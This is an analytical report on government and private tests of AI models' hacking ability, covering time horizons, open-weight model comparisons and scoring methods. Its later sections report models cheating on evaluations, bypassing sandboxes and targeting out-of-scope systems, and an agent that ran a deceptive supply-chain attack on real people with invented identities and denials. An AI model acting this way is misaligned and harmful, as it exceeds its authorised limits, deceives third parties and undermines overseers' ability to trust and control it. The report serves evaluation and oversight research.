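Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI's estimate for the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the February rate. Someone comparing a 2-hour horizon from one tester with a 14-hour horizon from another might therefore mistake a difference in budget for a year of progress. In the Lyptus study, one model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

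The token budget also affects the estimated pace of improvement, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the February estimate steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9, and annual growth would rise from 5.9-fold to about 17-fold. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two fits cover different periods.

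The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but not its exact size. The 14-hour horizon is longer than the 12-hour maximum in the suite as of May, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on observed failures. The 2-hour figure seems low, given Mythos Preview's perfect record on the long tasks at the same budget. It may come from a trend line that includes weaker models, or from failures on shorter tasks.

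Comparisons between models at the same token budget are more reliable. When AISI matched open-weight models with the closed models they most resembled, the matches were the same at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million. But the same token budget costs different amounts with different models. At advertised prices, a full-budget range attempt cost $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts are little use if DeepSeek can't complete the attack.

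AISI now wants testers to report results as a curve over a range of budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more computing no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. Any such figure will need regular revision. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance leveled off in every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time.

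### Estimates since the summer

AISI doesn't appear to have published a new doubling time since that second study, but its later statements describe the pace in words. On 1 December 2026, it reported a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, after two OpenAI models took over its hardest range. AISI also said there was no evidence the acceleration would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

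AISI had been revising its forecasts upward all year but still underestimated the pace. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve that range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The failed prediction is evidence against the slower trends, but it can't be converted into a doubling time because a range without a known route has no reliable human completion time. The computing budget also mattered. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median GPT-6.2 Astra run as 73.1 million tokens and $168, so the 50-million-token limit from AISI's studies would have cut off at least half of the successful attacks.

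## Kimi K3, a joint British and American test of a Chinese model

Most of the results so far are for American models whose developers keep the weights private, but Chinese developers often publish theirs. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July.

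The institutes called their findings preliminary. They ran only some of their usual cyber tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted. CAISI had tested another Chinese model that summer by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, but this wasn't yet possible with Kimi K3. The published results come from one range, The Last Ones, and one exploit-writing benchmark, ExploitBench.

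### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

Kimi K3 completed 17 of the range's 32 steps on average. The strongest US models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, averaged 11. It had previously been the best open-weight model for hacking.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in 1 of its 10 attempts. It completed 170 steps across the ten attempts, 32 of them in the successful one, so the other nine averaged about 15. A typical attempt therefore got roughly as far as those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

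Kimi K3 finished once in 10 attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for its success rate. The difference from the best US model, which finished 7 times in 10, is unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.02, two-sided Fisher's exact test). But ten attempts are too few to show whether Kimi K3 differs from GPT-5.5, which finished 3 times in 10 (*p* = 0.58).

The UK AISI / CAISI assessment concluded from this one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once inside, much as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview. The low success rate is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who can fail unnoticed can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

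### How ExploitBench works

An exploit is code or input that lets an attacker use a flaw in software. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, tests how well models write exploits for 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find the flaw itself.

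For each vulnerability, 16 flags record how far the exploit goes. The lowest levels are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Higher levels require reading and writing the program's memory, then taking control of what it does next. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. CAISI reports the percentage of flags that a model captures across all the tasks.

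Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about five of 16 flags per vulnerability, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The strongest US models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

The institutes didn't name those US models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI had named its comparison models in the GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, and the two sets of scores are more informative together.

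| Model | ExploitBench score, GLM-5.2 assessment | ExploitBench score, Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 32.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | not listed |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | not listed |
| Strongest US models, average | not listed | 76.2% |

Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed leaders but only about 6 behind Opus 4.8 and 8.5 behind GPT-5.5. It could therefore be "far behind the frontier" and still fairly close to models that American customers were already using. The smaller gaps are approximate because the test setup may have changed between the two assessments. GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points from one to the other, which is more than chance would usually produce.

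### CAISI's single scale for cyber ability

CAISI also combines each model's cyber results into one number, using a method inspired by item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory for exams, to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In CAISI's version, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

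*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A statistical program finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results. Models don't all need to take the same tests, because the difficulty estimates make their results comparable.

CAISI then presents ability in points, with 400 points equal to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a lead of *D* points multiplies them by 10^(*D*/400). A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1 and the stronger model's are 3.16 to 1, which is a 76% chance. On a harder task, where the weaker model has a 10% chance, the same lead gives the stronger model a 26% chance.

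The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of success. That can't be right in general, because a 50% chance can't increase tenfold. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain would raise it to 91%.

Kimi K3's score has a wider confidence interval than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. In a simplified version of the benchmark, with 41 pass-or-fail tasks and a 32% chance of passing each, the standard error of the model's ability would be (400/ln 10)/√(41 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 58 points. The 95% interval would then be about 114 points either way, and four times as many tasks would halve it.

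Cyber ability also isn't really one quantity, a problem that more exploit-writing tasks wouldn't solve. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but lost by 66% to 71% on CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Kimi K3 might likewise have placed higher or lower if the institutes had run the rest of their tests, so its position on the chart is best read as its skill at exploiting one browser engine.

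### The lag in months

In a separate analysis in July, AISI tried to estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as good as today's best closed ones. A gap in points doesn't measure that time. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results, then counted the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 of AISI's narrow tasks as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

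The headline range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the leading models for hacking even then, so by that measure DeepSeek was more than seven months behind.

The joint assessment does not estimate how many months Kimi K3 lagged behind the leading models, but AISI's method can be applied to Kimi K3's average of 17 steps on The Last Ones. That average is between Opus 4.6's 16 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's 22. Those models date from February and April, so Kimi K3 was roughly three to five months behind. This is compatible with its large deficit on ExploitBench because American models had improved so quickly since the spring that a lag of a few months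 could produce a large gap in scores.

For the same reason, AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models released before those advances.

Lower costs also matter to an attacker. AISI estimated that a full-budget attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the price of one with Opus 4.6. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Not all Chinese models are cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on its general index, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

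### Whether the comparison was fair

The institutes tested the US models with their filters and other system-level safeguards disabled, but tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards in place. The comparison of what the models can do still seems fair, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the exploits or attacks.

The comparison is less fair as a measure of what the public can get from the models, because Kimi K3 would attempt this work for anyone, while a customer of the US companies would first have to get past the filters. The joint assessment doesn't report how the US models would have scored with the filters on, so it can't show which model would have been more useful to an ordinary attacker.

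CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how easily refusal rates can mislead. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that gave no malicious purpose. A developer could truthfully report a high refusal rate for a model that still writes exploits when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose.

Unequal elicitation is harder to rule out. AISI acknowledged that it hadn't looked for settings or tools that suited the models in its study of open-weight models, and said this "likely slightly underestimates" their ability. The underestimate may be more than slight, since AISI once raised another model's score by nearly 10 points with two weeks of such work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, even though the prompt only specifies how to lay out the answer.

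CAISI also checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. The joint assessment reports no similar check for Kimi K3, and the institutes had only a week. With 10 more points on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 would still have been 34 points behind the leaders, so the main finding would probably hold. But it would have matched GPT-5.5, which would have changed the estimate of how many months it was behind.

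The choice of benchmark may matter even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, in which models looked for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security had built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But the tasks were much narrower than a network attack, and each model worked through a list of leads inside the firm's own software. The result doesn't contradict the official one, but it shows that tests on a browser engine and one simulated company are too narrow to establish that Chinese models trail in cyber generally.

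### CAISI's series on Chinese models and its use in Washington

CAISI had been comparing Chinese and American models since 2025. Its first such report tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, the performance gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best US model solved 20 to 80% more tasks.

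CAISI's report also found the American option 35% cheaper on average, based on a comparison of DeepSeek V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, a small model of similar ability. This comparison is reasonable for a buyer who only needs that level of performance. AISI later compared a newer DeepSeek model with Opus 4.5 and found the Chinese model far cheaper, so which country's models look like better value depends largely on which American model is used.

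In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks used in the o1 test. DeepSeek V3.1 also solved 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking came closer to GPT-5 on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, where it scored 50.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. CAISI also measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points and how many people had downloaded it. These measures have little to do with hacking, but they fit the centre's task of comparing American AI with that of adversaries.

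The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 is the most detailed on cyber ability. It found the model similar to Opus 4.6, consistent with AISI's result on narrow tasks. The two institutes used different tasks, so the agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

American officials presented these findings as proof of national leadership. After the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". After the Kimi K3 assessment, he posted that the model remained behind America's leading systems and credited the country's innovators. The statement was accurate, but it left out the successful network attack and the safeguards that hadn't prevented it, which matter more to anyone defending a network.

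Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggested this could explain the test results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploits. The explanation is plausible, but a low exploit score is weak evidence for it, because Kimi K3 would also have scored low if Moonshot had put little effort into training it to write exploits.

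A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) stressed the danger from Chinese models more than the American lead. It found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, partly because of their "near-frontier performance", and compared them to the Huawei equipment that American networks later had to remove at great expense. A lag of a few months can support either message, since it means that American models are ahead but Chinese models are close behind.

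### Tests since the weights came out

AISI said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once the weights were public. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, still describes a selective set of tests, and no fuller official result for the released model appears to have been published since. According to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, a private company tested the model in August in a sandbox that AISI had developed and reported that the model escaped.

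Official and private testers soon moved on to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and says the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment on 30 October that found the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

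*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic also ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. Anthropic isn't a neutral tester, because it competes with Z.ai and has argued that releasing such weights is dangerous. But its result fits the US government's estimate, given in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American leaders. In July neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had produced a complete exploit on this benchmark. An open-weight model had repeated the spring's jump within about four months, at least on exploit writing.

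Progress on long attacks is less clear. In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar, though not identical, test.

Irregular also found a problem that could affect ExploitBench. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Remembering the original code makes an altered line easier to spot. V8 is also open source, and ExploitBench uses real vulnerabilities with published fixes, so some of any model's score may come from memory. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed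 models, so memory could inflate the scores of both open and closed models without necessarily changing their ranking.

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba and Tencent made similar cuts while the Chinese government considered banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. These changes don't affect copies of the original Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

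## Rule-breaking by models during cyber tests

A test score can overstate a model's skill, as when remembered code helped GLM-5.3 find planted flaws in Irregular's test. Models can also break a test's rules, and in July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for rule-breaking had attempted it. Testers then have to decide how to score the affected runs, and their choice can change the result slightly or enormously.

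### What counts as cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow, using an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules. Scope matters because these tests ask models to hack. Breaking into the target machine is part of the task, but attacking the machine running the test is cheating.

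The label describes what a model did, and AISI says it doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. When AISI asked models about their actions afterwards, some acknowledged what they had done but said it was allowed. AISI thought these models might have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

CAISI uses a broader definition. According to Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up its work in late 2025, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers built it, even if it breaks no stated rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. That is right for judging a score, since a copied answer doesn't demonstrate hacking skill even if the model treated copying as allowed. But this definition makes CAISI's figures weak evidence of whether models disobey instructions.

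### AISI's study of five models

AISI examined runs on capture-the-flag tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each of the five models. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
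| Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The intervals are somewhat too narrow if the runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks, as AISI's usually do. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out such a link, though Mythos Preview's low rate shows that a very capable model doesn't have to cheat more than a weaker one.

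AISI detected the cases with a monitor, another language model that read the full sequence of reasoning and actions in each run. AISI staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples they had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, AISI calls the percentages lower bounds, which is correct only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms.

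The percentages count attempts, including failed ones, so it would be wrong to subtract 14 points from GPT-5.4's scores. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and it said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had achieved a reported success by cheating. This review is especially important on the ranges, where a finding can depend on very few runs. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once, so a hidden shortcut in that run would invalidate the conclusion that it can carry out the whole attack.

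The common shortcuts were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. Models often tried more than one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the OpenAI models mostly searched online or attacked other systems, while the Claude models tended to bypass their sandbox restrictions.

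In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own infrastructure, setting off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. A week after the study came out, AISI detected a more serious incident, in which agents had acted against real people and organisations.

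Hard or impossible tasks probably encourage this behaviour, because models run out of permitted approaches. OpenAI later built a test around such tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. AISI's figure for the same model was 12.6%. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, also found that the measured rate depends on task framing, tool permissions, the grader and the agent scaffold. AISI's percentages could therefore be very different on another set of tasks.

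Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong in fewer than half the cases. Their written reasoning was only slightly more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

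### CAISI's transcript search and its advice

In 2025, CAISI had already searched its old test records for cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three language models read each transcript alongside a list of known cheating methods, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated suspected cheating from 1 to 10 for confidence, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

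CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used published solutions to solve Cybench tasks in three runs, and o3 did so in one. Those runs made up about 0.3% of the logs. The share was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where some models overwhelmed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly.

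*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the security company Dreadnode, found far more cheating on the same benchmark. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and gave them web search tools. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 78 of their 210 passes (37%) involved it. That is about 15% of all runs, which is the fairer comparison with CAISI's 0.3%. Most of the models were newer than CAISI's, and the search tools made it easier to look up answers. The 37% figure probably overstates how many passes depended on cheating, because the researchers counted any pass with a sign of it, even if the model might have solved the task anyway.

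CAISI acknowledged that its own instructions were part of the problem, because they never told models not to look up Cybench solutions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* now advises testers to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and only those. It also recommends combining automated transcript review with human checks. It advises that reviewers be oversensitive at first, because testers can remove false alarms later but won't see the cases that a lenient reviewer misses. CAISI also wants testers to share transcripts, or at least explain how they reviewed them.

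Developers don't always check carefully for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the four companies in their study that evaluate cyber ability, and none of the reports described auditing the results for it. The institutes have an advantage because they review transcripts.

A repair that blocks one shortcut can leave another open. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task where the testers had blocked access to a hidden answer. The original shortcut no longer worked when replayed, but a readable copy of the answer remained elsewhere, and the model found it in one of seven new attempts. Testers therefore need to run new attempts after a repair, as well as check that the old shortcut fails.

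### How a shortcut changes a score

Suppose a model makes 100 runs and the automatic grader marks 60 as solved, but a reviewer finds that 8 of the 60 used a shortcut. The testers can leave the score at 60%, count the shortcuts as failures and report 52%, or drop the 8 runs and report 52 out of 92, about 57%.

Each choice is a guess about what the model would have done without the shortcut. The 52% figure assumes it would have failed all eight times, and the 60% figure assumes it would have succeeded every time. Dropping the runs assumes it would have succeeded about as often as in the other 92. That probably overstates the model's ability if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard, because removing those runs makes the remaining test easier.

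CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common. This is practical, but it can distort a comparison if testers apply the first rule to a model that rarely cheats and the second to one that cheats often.

In this example the choice changes the score by at most 8 points, but it can affect a time horizon much more. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

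| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which would represent more than a year and a half of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated from METR's data. The estimates differ this much because long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon, and dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of them. AISI's cyber horizons could be just as fragile, since its suite also has few long tasks.

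The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it used the long-term trend and scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That judgement seems reasonable, but the test itself contributed very little to it.

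### When a strict score is too low

Marking every shortcut as a failure can badly underestimate what a model can do. In the Dreadnode study, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks when the prompt had no rule against cheating, but only 8 of those passes were clean, so a strict score would have been 35%. When the researchers told it to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all of them cleanly, for a score of 87%.

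Opus 4.8 solved 8 tasks cleanly the first time and tried to cheat on the other 15. To reach 20 clean passes, it must have solved at least 12 of those 15 without cheating. The researchers ran each task only once per prompt and estimated that chance could change a result by about four tasks, much less than the rise from 8 to 20. Cybench is public, so memory of published solutions may have helped the model in the clean runs. Even so, its cheating was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the tasks.

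A harsher prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the model's clean passes to 14. It may have discouraged legitimate methods as well as forbidden ones, a risk CAISI raised when it warned that overly restrictive rules can hide real ability. Across all the models, though, average clean scores were higher with either warning than with none.

The kind of shortcut also matters to a tester concerned about attacks. Finding a published solution or copying the answer from the test software inflates the score, because a criminal attacking a real company's network would have no such answers to find. But a model that breaks into a system outside the permitted target may have shown the skill the tester is worried about, since a real attacker wouldn't respect that limit. Some internet use may also show relevant skill. CAISI allows access only to software packages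 and approved sites in its cyber tests, which reduces copying, but it acknowledges that full access can be the most realistic way to find the limit of a model's ability.

Scoring all shortcuts the same way will therefore be wrong for some of them. If 5 of the 8 shortcuts in the earlier example were copied answers and 3 were successful attacks by a forbidden route, 52% would be the right score for work within the rules, but someone estimating the danger from an attacker might reasonably count the 3 attacks and use 55%. Readers can choose between these scores only if the testers report how many shortcuts of each kind they found.

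## The July 2026 incident at AISI

In the last week of July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test went beyond the simulated network they were meant to attack and targeted real people. They used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them, so they didn't have to escape from a sandbox. AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months and changed how it runs its ranges.

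### What the agents did

AISI ran seven models on a new range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It did 122 runs in total, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on the simulated network. AISI found that agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 of the runs. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals for the share of runs affected.

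| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The runs were not independent. If they had been, the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have been unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.02, two-sided Fisher's exact test). One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so its choices may have raised the count in other runs. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

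That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting harmful code into software that other people rely on. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted AISI's technical report at length and reproduced its diagram of the episode. The agent searched GitHub for terms related to its task and chose a public project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. Even a successful attack would probably not have helped the agent reach its goal.

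The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code, then used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. It also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for AI coding tools. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and had a second account pose as an independent reviewer. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The diagram's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

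AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding, and that the outcome depended on people being alert. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the change.

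### Detection and containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity. They found the malicious code change and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

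Over the following days, AISI's staff searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted.

The one-hour response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started about three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it because the agent happened to use Tor. If the agent had contacted the same people over an ordinary connection, it might have continued until somebody read its transcript.

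### Why it happened

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, but it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection. It had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed such instructions.

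The misconfigured prompts only partly explain the agents' behavior, which also occurred in some runs where the agents had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled filters. His criticism of the network is fair, because AISI's virtual machines separated the agents from its other systems but didn't stop them from acting against third parties. The disabled filters explain less of the result. They would probably have blocked some of the activity, but turning them off doesn't instruct a model to deceive anyone, and 112 of the 122 runs had no unsanctioned actions.

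AISI also had a recent warning from its own study of cheating, published four days before the behaviour began. The study included the case of the agent that tried to reach AISI's own infrastructure, which also involved a misconfigured task and an open connection. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* notes that OpenAI had also disclosed a real-world attack by its agents four days before AISI's test, and asks why AISI went ahead without better controls.

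AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and CAISI was already restricting internet access in its cyber tests. AISI could therefore have used a safer setup before July.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

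In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent's written reasoning gave mixed evidence. According to Obsolete, the agent first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm. It then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation, and eventually concluded that it was on the real GitHub and that the consequences were real. It continued the attack anyway, which is hard to explain as an innocent mistake.

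On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on Mythos 5's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, which recreated the test as a simulation. According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

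The edits did not reduce the attack rate. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated.

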